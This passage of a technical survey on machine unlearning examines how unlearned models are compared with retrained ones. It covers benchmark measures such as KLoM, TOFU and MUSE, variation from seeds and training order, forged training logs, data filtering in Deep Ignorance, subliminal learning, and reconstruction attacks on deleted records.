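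Sarmasarkar and colleagues turned this idea into an audit. They repeatedly trained a network on the retain set and a random half of some candidate batches, then unlearned that half. An attacker who knew the starting weights and the order of the data, but otherwise saw only outputs, had to guess which batches the network had trained on. The more often the attacker guessed correctly, the larger $\varepsilon$ had to be.

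On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, with a randomly chosen forget set and $\delta=0$, they found that $\varepsilon$ was at least 79.5 for gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning. It was at least 142.5 for a method whose guarantee assumes a convex, or bowl-shaped, loss, which neural networks don't have. These values are far too large for the definition to provide a useful guarantee. The results also depended on the data. For a network trained on Shakespeare's text, the lower bound for gradient ascent was only 0.17.

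The limits were close to zero for two methods whose guarantees do apply to neural networks. These results are consistent with the guarantees but are only weak evidence for them, because the limit for one of the two methods, model clipping, was still about zero when its guarantee allowed an $\varepsilon$ of 100,000.

### The benchmark measures of 2024

Three measures from 2024 differ in how strictly they compare unlearned models with retrained ones. The strictest is KLoM (KL divergence of margins), from Georgiev and colleagues. It uses the margin, which is roughly how strongly a classifier favours the correct label over the others. For each input, the researcher collects the margins from many retrained and many unlearned networks, then calculates the KL divergence between the two distributions.

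KLoM fixes a defect in U-LiRA, an earlier test based on membership inference. A method that made every network guess at random would pass U-LiRA, because the networks would treat forgotten and never-used examples alike. The method would fail KLoM, however, because retrained networks don't guess at random.

KLoM comes close to the standard of equal output distributions, but it is computed one input at a time. Suppose retrained models classify two photographs either both correctly or both incorrectly, with even odds, while unlearned models always classify exactly one of them correctly. The results for each photograph alone could be the same under both procedures, even though the joint behaviour is completely different.

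The larger obstacle is the amount of computation required. The organisers of a 2023 unlearning competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS also compared outputs over many runs, and their guidelines called for more than 500 copies of the model. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, report that the ranking of the leading entries stayed stable under several variations of the evaluation, so versions that need less computation may be possible. But Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, judged that hundreds of runs would take too much computation for language models.

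TOFU therefore compares a single pair of models. Its data are 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, a language model can know about them only from fine-tuning on these data. The reference model is the same language model fine-tuned without the authors in the forget set, so nobody has to repeat the initial training.

For each question about a forgotten author, TOFU calculates a truth ratio, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded correct answer, adjusted for length. If the question is which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in, the correct answer is historical fiction and one wrong answer is romance. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distributions of truth ratios in the unlearned model and the reference model. The forget quality is the test's $p$-value, and a high value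 means the test found no clear difference.

TOFU compares distributions over questions rather than over training runs, so it belongs with the comparisons of outputs on a test set. It is also looser than Yu and colleagues' distance, because two models can have the same distribution of ratios even if their ratios differ on individual questions. A high $p$-value means only that the test did not detect a difference, which is more likely with fewer questions, and the smallest forget set has 40. Even so, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tested reached a $p$-value of 0.05 on that set, and on larger sets the models with high forget quality had become unusable.

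Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, test language models on news articles and the Harry Potter books. Their privacy-leakage score relies on a membership inference attack. A number called the AUC summarises how well the attack separates forgotten text from text that the model never trained on, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance:

$$\mathrm{PrivLeak}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

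If the AUC is 0.5 for the retrained model and 0.9 for the unlearned one, the score is 0.8, or 80 on the percentage scale that many papers use. A large negative score means that the model still shows signs of having been trained on the forgotten text. A large positive score means that unlearning went too far and the model now predicts the text worse than text it had never seen, which also reveals that the model was altered. Only one of the eight methods that Lee and colleagues tested avoided severe leakage. PrivLeak compares one summary number per model, so like an accuracy match it leaves most of the models' behaviour unexamined.

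### What has followed

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, object that TOFU's score depends on which answers the researcher checks. They tried to remove the smallest forget set from a language model with gradient ascent. The base-10 logarithm of the forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, although the model still reproduced the original answers word for word. When they checked those original answers instead of reworded ones, the score fell to −31.05.

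This example is less damaging than it looks, because −5.03 corresponds to a $p$-value of about 0.00001, so the test still rejected the match. A more serious case came from the largest forget set, on which the IHL method reached a nearly perfect forget quality. When asked for the profession of one invented author's father, the resulting model repeated the word "the", while models that had never trained on the author gave plausible answers, such as dermatologist or videographer.

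Their alternative, FADE, samples answers from both models and measures how much less probability each model assigns to the other's answers. In their tests on TOFU, no method achieved a distance nearly as small as the one between retrained models that differed only in random seed.

The results were worse for image generators. After a method called ESD removed Van Gogh's style, a classifier found that style in none of the generated images. But unlearning had moved the model further from the retrained one, increasing the distance from 108.2 to 209.4. Two retrained models were only 1.92 apart. When asked for a Van Gogh, the retrained generators drew in a consistent but wrong style, whereas the unlearned one drew in hardly any style at all.

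The older measures remain in use. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) combines TOFU, MUSE and the hazardous-knowledge benchmark WMDP in one framework, and also evaluates the measures. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) evaluates 13 measures for models that handle both images and text. Among these, TOFU's Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was the best at separating models that should pass from models that should fail, but it was less robust than the plain truth ratio. *GROM* (2026), which proposes a fast unlearning method, still reports PrivLeak. Its method scores −3.80 on MUSE's news articles, while two older methods score more than 100.

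All these comparisons need a retrained model, which developers of large language models rarely have. Yoon and colleagues recommend using the strongest reasonable substitute and stating what it is. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) uses no reference model and tests whether the model still depends statistically on the forgotten data.

Some recent measures also go beyond outputs. *SUPREME* includes the distance between the unlearned and retrained models' weights, layer by layer. Zero means that the networks are the same, but other values are hard to interpret, since the two networks that both compute $6x$ are about 3.16 apart. *RULER* (2026) measures how similar the two models' representations of each forgotten record are, and subtracts the similarity typical of retained records. A result of zero means that the two models' representations are as similar for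 forgotten records as they typically are for retained ones. *Learning with Unlearning* adds a relearning test, which trains a copy of the unlearned model on the forget set for five epochs (passes through the data) to see how readily the lost performance returns.

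## Which retrained model to match: random seeds, training order and forged records

Most of these measures assume there is only one retrained model, but retraining a network twice on the same photographs produces two different networks, and a developer who trains a model in stages has to choose their order. A dishonest developer may even be able to forge a record that makes an unaltered model appear to be a retrained one.

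### Different seeds give different networks

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. It determines a network's initial weights and the order of the training photographs.

Even the same seed doesn't guarantee the same network. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, repeated recorded training steps from the same weights on the same batches and got slightly different results. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the total because each addition involves rounding. Turning off the setting that allowed this removed the differences on identical hardware but not between two types of processor.

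The formal definition of exact unlearning allows for this variation because it compares distributions over many runs. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) also uses the distribution of retrained models as its reference. On this view, a single retrained network is one sample from the population that an unlearned model should resemble.

A few systems do have a unique retrained version. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) describes one that keeps pretrained lower layers fixed and fits only the last layer, using ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights). The best weights depend on the data only through two sums over the examples. To delete an example, the engineer subtracts its terms from both sums and recalculates the weights, which gives exactly the same result as retraining without it. The order of additions and deletions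 makes no difference. But this removes an example's influence completely only if the fixed layers were never trained on it.

For ordinary networks, evaluators need to know how much results vary with the seed. They often train one network and apply an unlearning method to it several times, with a new seed each time. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, compared 11 such runs with training 11 networks and unlearning each one once. They used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-100 and on a version that groups its 100 classes into 20.

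The two designs disagreed most for SSD and LFSSD, which are deterministic. Repeated runs from one trained network always produce the same unlearned network, but the unlearned networks' accuracy on the forget and retain sets varied widely across the 11 trained networks.

A standard formula explains the problem. If $Z$ is the accuracy after unlearning and $S$ the seed used in the original training, then

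$$\operatorname{Var}(Z)=\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Z\mid S]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Z\mid S)\big]$$

The first term is the variation between trained networks, and the second is the average variation between unlearning runs from the same network. Running a method many times from one network does not measure the first term. Suppose a deterministic method lowers forget accuracy to 0% on half of all trained networks and to 40% on the other half. A researcher who starts from one network will report either 0% or 40%, with no sign of uncertainty, although the standard deviation across networks is 20 percentage points.

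Lanyon and colleagues measured how widely accuracies spread, but not whether the ranking of methods changed. It easily could, since a rival method that always reached 10% would look worse than this one on half of the networks and better on the other half. The size of the problem remains uncertain because they compared only one set of runs of each design per dataset.

Seed variation also weakens the evidence from a match with a single retrained network. If half of retrained networks label a photograph "ship" and half label it "bird", an original model that labels it "ship" agrees with half of them before any unlearning. An evaluator needs several retrained networks to identify the photographs on which agreement is evidence of unlearning.

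### Training in a different order

Developers usually train language models in stages, for example on general text first, then on instructions and then on safe behaviour. Yu and colleagues asked whether an unlearning method can match a retrained model without information about the order of the stages. They studied local methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. These methods are attractive because the computation they need doesn't grow with the size of the retain set.

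Their proof concerns linear regression with more weights than examples. One model trains on dataset A and then on dataset B, and the other trains on B and then on A. Each stage minimises

$$\|X\theta-y\|^2+\mu\|\theta-\theta_{\text{prev}}\|^2$$

where $X$ and $y$ are the inputs and targets, $\theta$ the weights and $\theta_{\text{prev}}$ the weights from the previous stage. The second term discourages large changes, so the final weights depend on the order. Both models then go through gradient ascent on the same $k$ forgotten examples, with inputs $X_U$ and targets $y_U$. The argument has four steps:

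1. With squared error as the loss and step size $\eta$, each ascent step changes the weights by $\frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^\top(X_U\theta-y_U)$.
2. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels the targets. The difference between the weights after $t$ steps is therefore $\Delta_t=(I+M)^t\Delta_0$, where $M=\frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^\top X_U$.
3. The part of the difference that lies in the directions of the forgotten inputs grows at every step, and the rest stays constant. Yu and colleagues prove that the growing part is not zero at the start and that a large enough test set will detect it. The squared distance between the models' predictions eventually grows at least as fast as a constant times $(1+\rho)^{2t}$, with $\rho>0$.
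4. Once that distance exceeds $4\varepsilon$, the two models cannot both be within $\varepsilon$ of the same retrained model.

Suppose two models each have one weight and are updated on one forgotten example with input 1, using a step size of 0.05. Each step increases the difference between their weights by 10%, so weights that start 0.01 apart are about 1.17 apart after 50 steps.

The theorem guarantees failure only after enough steps, so both models might pass close to the target before then. Giving each model its own target, retrained in its own order, would not help for long, because the two targets stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned models keep separating.

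A stronger reservation is that gradient ascent is unstable whatever the training order. Squared error has no upper limit, so ascent keeps pushing the model's predictions away from the forgotten targets unless the engineer stops it. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) reports that in logistic regression, combining ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set can leave a model further from the retrained one than the original was. The theorem's exponential rate therefore comes partly from gradient ascent, not only from the training order.

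Yu and colleagues tested whether order matters in language models within a realistic number of steps. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with about 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, in four stages: following instructions, TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set. Yu and colleagues made four versions of each model, placing the refusals first, second, third or fourth and keeping the other stages in the same order. All four versions have the same retraining recipe, because removing the refusals always leaves the same three stages in the same order.

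For the largest Qwen model, one epoch of gradient ascent on the refusals had these effects:

| Position of the refusal stage | Fall in log probability of refusals | Change in mathematics accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.12 | +5.9 |
| Second | 1.37 | −7.5 |
| Third | 2.70 | −22.5 |
| Fourth | −0.86 | +0.7 |

The same procedure changed mathematics accuracy by amounts that differed by up to 28 percentage points between models trained on the same data. In the last row, it even made refusals more likely. Yu and colleagues also tried two related methods, NPO and SimNPO. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the refusals had come last. They did not measure how closely each version matched a retrained model, but versions that differ this much cannot all match the same one.

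Training order also affected how far forgetting spread. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a Llama model on 40 unsafe requests, each with a refusal and two differently worded compliant answers. They repeated the training in six orders, each time using gradient ascent afterward to unlearn one of the two wordings. In four orders, only that wording became less likely. In the other two, both wordings became less likely than the refusal.

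They also found that some versions of the smaller Llama models gave nearly identical predictions on the tested prompts before unlearning but diverged once it began. All versions had trained on the same data, so a difference in how two networks respond to further training does not by itself show that one was trained on data the other was not.

Yu and colleagues limit their conclusion to local methods. It doesn't cover methods that use the retain set, training schemes designed to make later deletion easier, or certified methods that need more access to the model or data. They say that, for a model trained in stages, a method can have at most two of three properties: using only the forget set, ignoring the training history, and matching the retrained model.

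The order of deletion requests can matter as well. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?*, started from one trained network and changed only the order in which an approximate deletion method processed a fixed set of requests. Five requests can be processed in 120 orders, and different orders can produce different final models. If each update brings different starting models closer together, the result depends mainly on the last few requests. Retraining once on the remaining data avoids this problem because it doesn't process the requests one at a time.

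A stricter standard would exclude all dependence on order. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) mentions history-independent data structures, whose contents in memory do not reveal even the insertion order of the surviving items. A language model trained in stages would fail this standard even if no one had requested a deletion.

### The same weights with and without the data

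Yu and colleagues argue that the retrained model can be impossible to reach. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a developer may be able to claim a match without changing the model at all, which can make the target too easy to reach.

A batch affects a training step only through its average gradient. Suppose a network has one weight, and a batch of three photographs has gradients of 1, 3 and 5. A batch of three other photographs with gradients of 2, 3 and 4 has the same average, so it would move the weight by the same amount. If someone asks the developer to delete the photograph with gradient 5, the developer can leave the network unchanged and claim to have used the second batch.

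An auditor might ask for a training log that lists the batch and the weights at every step, then repeat each step and check that the result matches the logged weights to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The developer would forge such a log by keeping all the weights and replacing every batch that contained the deleted photograph.

Thudi and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They drew random batches from the remaining data and kept the one that best reproduced the original step. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was around one millionth, not counting hardware noise. Larger batches make forging easier because their average gradients vary less. If $b$ is the batch size and $\sigma^2$ the total variance of single-example gradients, the chance that a batch's average gradient lies $\varepsilon$ or more from the overall mean is at most $\sigma^2/(b\varepsilon^2)$,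 so doubling the batch size halves this bound.

"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that no one can tell from a model's weights whether it has unlearned something, because training can reach the same weights with and without the deleted data. It argues that unlearning is a property of the procedure that produced the model, so a developer must show which procedure they ran.

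The obvious reply is that the formal definitions already concern procedures. They compare how likely each procedure is to produce a given setting of the weights, whereas a forged log shows only that retraining could produce it. Ordinary retraining draws its batches at random and would hardly ever draw the forged sequence.

Thudi and colleagues answer that one could change how the batches are drawn. If each forged sequence has the same total probability as the original sequences it replaces, training on the forged batches gives the same distribution of weights as training on all the data, so leaving the model unchanged would count as unlearning.

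The answer fails under a carefully stated definition. Sarmasarkar and colleagues give the reference procedure only the retain set, and they require the same procedure to work for every forget set. This rules out choosing forged batches to imitate the deleted photograph, because that choice depends on knowing what the photograph would have contributed at each step. Golatkar and colleagues' certificates of forgetting rule it out for the same reason.

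Sarmasarkar and colleagues also show that the definition does not require the seed to be secret. The two certified methods they audited keep their guarantees even if an observer knows the starting weights and the order of the data, because other randomness, such as noise added to the gradients, protects the deleted examples.

Thudi and colleagues accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees. But they argue that someone must still check that the developer ran the method, which an auditor cannot do from the final weights alone.

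### Whether forging works in practice

Suliman and colleagues tested whether an auditor could tell forged steps from honest ones. At standard numerical precision, repeating an honest step on the same processor changed the resulting weights by no more than about one millionth. When a forger had to replace every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times larger than the largest honest error. Under bfloat16, a less precise number format, it was still about 100 times larger.

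Replacing one example in a large batch was easier, but in batches of 2,000 the error still ranged from about 10 to nearly 100,000 times the honest level. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, some forged steps were as accurate as honest ones. But a deleted example appears in every epoch, so the forger has to succeed each time. Forging was harder when the network had a high loss on the example, as it often does early in training.

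Choosing the tolerance is also difficult. An auditor who repeats steps on one type of processor may set the tolerance at $10^{-8}$ and then reject an honest log from another type, where the error can reach $10^{-6}$. Suliman and colleagues report that Baluta and others, in a paper on forging, proposed accepting no error and proved that existing attacks could not meet that standard. The zero-error standard works only if the auditor has the original hardware and software.

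Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, give a theoretical reason why close forgeries should be rare. They study the set of data points whose gradient is within $\varepsilon$ of the deleted point's gradient. Under certain smoothness conditions, the volume of this set shrinks at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $d$ is the number of values in a data point and $r$ is, roughly, the number of directions in which changing the point hardly affects the gradient. If $d-r$ is 20, making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller reduces the upper bound on the volume by a factor of 10 billion. A forger would therefore need unusual data points, which statistical tests could in principle detect. Forging could still be possible, because a forger can search for such points instead of drawing them at random.

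Cryptography offers another defence. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a framework that uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data. The proofs are meant to resist forged batches. Thudi and colleagues had already suggested verifiable computation but warned that it would not be enough by itself, because a developer could use the old log to choose the batches and then carry out the forged training openly.

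Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, cite forging as one reason to abandon the retrained model as the target. They would instead require statistical guarantees about how often a model produces unwanted outputs. They concede that a trusted third party might detect forgeries. But being able to fake a record of retraining doesn't show that real retraining fails to remove the data's influence.

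Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, raise the related problem that an auditor must compare the unlearned model with a "stochastic, unknown retrained model". They propose a criterion that the auditor can check using only the released model and the original data. Both proposals address how to verify a match, but not what a verified match would prove.

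### What these objections mean for sufficiency

Forging reveals a limit to what a match between two individual networks can prove. Suppose a developer keeps the original model unchanged and actually trains a second network on forged batches that reproduce the original's weights exactly. The two networks store the same information and behave identically. But the deleted photograph influenced the first network directly and the second through the choice of batches. Influence depends on how the weights were produced, so even identical weights cannot show that it is absent. A procedure can be shown to be free of this influence if it produces the same distribution of networks as a reference procedure that had no access to the photograph.

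If the goal is to remove knowledge, the history of the weights matters less, because two networks with identical weights have the same knowledge even if their training records differ. The first premise then becomes doubtful, since a network trained on batches chosen to imitate the deleted photograph may have learned what it would have learned from the photograph itself. Ordinary retraining avoids this problem because its batches are drawn without reference to the deleted data.

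Yu and colleagues' results count only against the third premise, and only for local methods applied to models trained in stages. They give reason to expect such methods to miss the retrained model, but they don't suggest that a match would be weaker evidence of lost knowledge. Seed variation affects whether a match is enough to show that knowledge is lost when an evaluator uses a single retrained network, because the unlearned model may agree with it by luck. Retraining several times can reduce that risk.

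## Whether a retrained model lacks the knowledge

The first premise must hold if the information appears only in the forget set. Suppose one deleted document contains a randomly generated 16-digit account number that appears nowhere else. Retraining computes the network's weights from the remaining data, the random seed and the program's settings, none of which contains the number. Nobody could therefore recover the number by inspecting the weights, and the retrained model has only a one in 10 quadrillion chance of guessing all 16 digits.

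Ordinary text is a less clear-cut case, but the result is similar. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 on texts from the MUSE benchmark, then repeated the fine-tuning with a tenth of the texts left out. Given the first half of each omitted passage, the model fine-tuned on all the texts exactly reproduced the rest 38.4% of the time, and the retrained model did so 1.3% of the time.

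### Language models trained without dangerous biology

A topic is harder to remove than a passage because many documents may cover it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model trained without documents on dual-use biology (biology with both legitimate and dangerous applications) would lack that knowledge. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), one on the full dataset and the others on filtered versions. The models trained on filtered data are in effect retrained models.

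The filter worked in stages:

1. A language model read 24,453 documents on the topic and listed key terms.
2. A program searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents passed.
3. The stricter filter removed every document that failed. This was 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in the final stage.
4. In the final stage, the weaker filter passed the flagged documents to a small text classifier, which reinstated those it judged harmless. This reduced the share removed there to 4.96%.

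O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP's biology questions, which cover knowledge related to biological threats without being directly dangerous. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on these questions, so the researchers dropped the ones that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, which measures the probability a model assigns to each answer without showing it the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format. Their knowledge of unrelated subjects was not noticeably worse.

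A model with a low score could still have dormant knowledge, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to recover it. They fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the forbidden topic. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times longer than models protected by existing methods, which alter a model after training.

A second experiment fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. This didn't change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its representations of harmful text. General articles could hardly have taught the model specialised virology, so most of the knowledge that came back must have been there already. The filtered models had no such knowledge to recover, which is good evidence for the first premise.

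The filtered models could still use the information if someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking made models worse at this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to understand a biology paper. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find the dangerous passage, a person could find it without the model, so the model's help may add little.

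These models were fairly weak. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered one scored 50% on the biology questions. A stronger model might infer more from the text the filter left in. The result may also apply only to factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other experiments in which filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness can emerge without any particular document.

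The filters were also deliberately broad. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of what it removed was unwanted. At those rates, if a dataset contained 1,000 unwanted documents, the filter would miss 20 and remove about 1,250 harmless ones. One cause, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), is that unwanted text often appears inside otherwise harmless documents. A developer who removes only a short list of known documents before retraining should expect a less thorough result than O'Brien and colleagues got by removing more than 8% of the data.

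### Facts that the remaining data repeat or imply

A retrained model can learn a deleted fact from another copy of it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. Liu and colleagues trained language models on 33.6 billion tokens and collected 50-token passages that each model could complete word for word from the first 25 tokens. A model with 1.6 billion parameters could complete 151,598 of them. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained new models from scratch.

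The retrained models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a random sample of the completed passages and found near-duplicates of every one, which the filter had missed because of small differences. A much stricter filter, which removed any stretch of text sharing five consecutive tokens with a deleted passage, reduced the share to about 1%. Most of the passages the models could still complete were predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals.

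They also fine-tuned models on altered copies of a recent text that the models had not seen. In one version, they replaced about half the tokens in each copy with random ones, in different places each time. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to reproduce the original exactly. A developer could therefore search the retain set for a deleted text, find no long matching passage, and still end up with a model that can recite it.

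The remaining data can also imply a fact that no document states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance between a known city and "City 50337", a code name for Paris. One statement, for example, put it 16,900 km from Sydney. One distance narrows the place down to a circle on the globe, a second usually to two points, and a third to one. No training document identified the place as Paris, and every known city was at least 2,000 km away to rule out easy guesses. When asked afterwards which country City 50337 was in or what people ate there, the model answered correctly more often than a baseline that allowed for lucky guesses. Its prompt contained none of the distances, and it wrote out no reasoning.

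The effect was unreliable. In another task, the model had to work out mathematical functions from examples of their inputs and outputs, and it never learned some of them. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task on which both were tested. Both are now old models, so their failures are weak evidence about what a current model would miss.

The same thing can happen inside an image classifier. A network retrained without images of airplanes may still have learned about wings from images of birds, so a probe (a small classifier trained on a hidden layer's representations) may be able to pick out airplanes.

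Retraining still removes the influence of the deleted examples, but it doesn't remove the knowledge, because the model learned the fact from other sources. It also fails to protect privacy if the person wanted to keep the fact from coming out, as with the patient whose brother's record mentions her diabetes.

### Training data written by the original model

Developers often train models on text that other models have written. Suppose a company trains a model on a document, has the model write practice questions, and adds those questions to its training data. If someone then asks the company to delete the document, retraining without it leaves the questions in place. The retrained model can learn the document's contents from any questions that repeat them.

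Generated text may also pass something on without mentioning it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and others, who told a teacher model to love cats and then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removed everything except numbers and separators. A student model trained only on these numbers sometimes developed a preference for cats. Cloud and others found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in an open Qwen model.

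Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. The experiments on open models used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. With a teacher that favored wolves, the share of the Qwen student's answers that mentioned wolves was 8.9% without training, 50.4% at rank 32, and 10.3% at rank 512. When Nief and colleagues updated all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

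The result also depended on the prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in 12.9% when the prompt omitted the standard opening instruction that had accompanied its training examples.

This is weak evidence against the first premise. Retraining from scratch updates every weight, which is closer to the case where Nief and colleagues found no effect. The experiments also passed on a preference that came from an instruction, rather than a fact the teacher had learned from a forget set. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the explanation may not cover the results for its models.

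The risk is more serious when the retain set includes text in which the original model openly repeated content from the deleted document. The document then still influences the retrained model in the ordinary sense, because it affected the original model, which affected the retained text. The retrained model may also keep the knowledge that was meant to be removed and expose private facts. The formal definitions do not account for this because they take the retain set as given, regardless of its origin. The natural remedy is to add the generated text to the forget set, but the developer needs a record of which model wrote what.

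### Deletions that depend on the model

The formal definitions usually assume that people choose what to delete without regard to the model, but in practice they may be reacting to it. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) gives the example of security researchers who publish an attack that identifies a particular group of people in the training data, after which more members of that group ask for deletion.

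*Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) shows that such reactions can reveal a deleted record even if the developer retrains perfectly. In its example, the "model" is the sum of the records in a database. Two of the records are −2 and 2, and an observer wants to know whether the third was −1 or 1. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative number reacts by asking for deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number does.

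| Record in question | Original records | Published sum | Records deleted | Sum after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2, −1, 2 | −1 | −2, −1 | 2 |
| 1 | −2, 1, 2 | 1 | 1, 2 | −2 |

The observer never sees the first sum or the deletion requests, but an observer who knows the rule can work out the missing record from the final sum. The record was −1 if the final sum is 2, and 1 if it is −2. This is possible because the missing record determined which other records remained.

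Chourasia and Shah also prove, more generally, that an algorithm can match retraining exactly, even when requests depend on earlier models, and still let an observer identify a record deleted at step $i$ with probability at least $1-(1/2)^{i-3}$. At step 10, this is more than 99%. The observer needs only one model released after the deletion but must be able to design the rule by which people respond.

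The more realistic worry is about small groups, because no real population follows a rule designed to leak a secret, and a few deletions from a dataset of millions would usually leave a faint trace. Chourasia and Shah describe a case in which someone identifies a person in the training data, and many members of that person's group have their own data deleted in response. The group's poor representation in the next model could reveal that the person belonged to it.

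They conclude that indistinguishability from a retrained model is the wrong standard for protecting deleted records. They would compare the released model with one produced without either the deleted record or any requests that it influenced. One way to meet this standard is to add differential privacy for the people who remain, which also limits how much any record can affect other people's requests. Suppose a method leaks at most $\varepsilon_{dd}$ about a deleted record when requests do not depend on earlier models, and each model leaks at most $\varepsilon_{dp}$ about any record still in the data. If people have seen $p$ earlier models before making their requests, the limit becomes

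$$\varepsilon_{dd}+p\,\varepsilon_{dp}$$

With $\varepsilon_{dd}=0.1$, $\varepsilon_{dp}=0.05$ and ten earlier models, the limit rises from 0.1 to 0.6.

Deletions that depend on the model prevent the removal of influence for much the same reason that forged batches do, which is that the deleted record affected which data replaced it. They also create a privacy risk, but they are a much smaller threat to the removal of knowledge. An observer who already knows how people respond can work out one deleted number from the final sum, but such deletions would not enable a retrained language model to recite the missing documents.

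Chourasia and Shah describe another leak in some methods designed to avoid full retraining, which save partial calculations to speed up later deletions. Even if each published model is nearly indistinguishable from a retrained one, the saved calculations can leak a little information about a deleted record each time a model is published. Chourasia and Shah prove that, for some such methods, an observer who sees enough models can identify the record. Retraining from scratch avoids this leak because it reuses no earlier calculations.

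### Comparing the models from before and after

*Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that for linear regression, the difference between the original and retrained models can reveal the deleted record in full.

Let $x$ be the deleted person's features, $y$ the value to predict, and $\beta^+$ and $\beta^-$ the weights before and after deletion. Let $C$ be the sum of $xx^\top$ over everyone in the original data, plus a constant term if the model penalises large weights. The equations for the best-fitting weights are

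$$C\beta^+=\sum_i x_iy_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad (C-xx^\top)\beta^-=\sum_i x_iy_i-xy$$

Subtracting the second from the first cancels everyone else's contribution and leaves

$$C(\beta^+-\beta^-)=(y-x^\top\beta^-)\,x$$

The expression in brackets is a single number, so the left-hand side is the deleted person's features multiplied by that number. Most regression models include a constant feature that equals 1 for everyone, so the corresponding entry on the left-hand side is the number itself. Dividing the left-hand side by that entry recovers the person's features.

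Suppose three people contribute the data points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 1), and the third asks for their data to be deleted. The best-fitting line changes from $y=\tfrac27+\tfrac27x$ to $y=x$, so the weights differ by $(\tfrac27,-\tfrac57)$. Here $C$ is $\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\4&10\end{pmatrix}$, and multiplying it by the difference gives $(-2,-6)$. Dividing by $-2$ gives $(1,3)$, so the deleted person's feature was 3. The new line predicts 3 for that person, and the factor $-2$ is the true value minus the prediction, so the true value was 1.

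An attacker doesn't know $C$ but can estimate it from similar public data. Bertran and colleagues did this with income data from the American Community Survey and reconstructed deleted records almost perfectly. Membership inference against a single model did little better than guessing, so the deletion request exposed people who had been fairly safe. They retrained each model in full, so the attack did not rely on a flaw in an approximate method.

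They also reconstructed recognisable CIFAR-10 photographs, though from simple classifiers that were only about 40–50% accurate. The attack requires access to the weights and works best when the data determine those weights uniquely. The weights of a fully retrained neural network vary with the random seed, which should make the comparison much noisier. But developers often keep a pretrained network's lower layers fixed and retrain only the last layer, and Bertran and colleagues' method covers that case.

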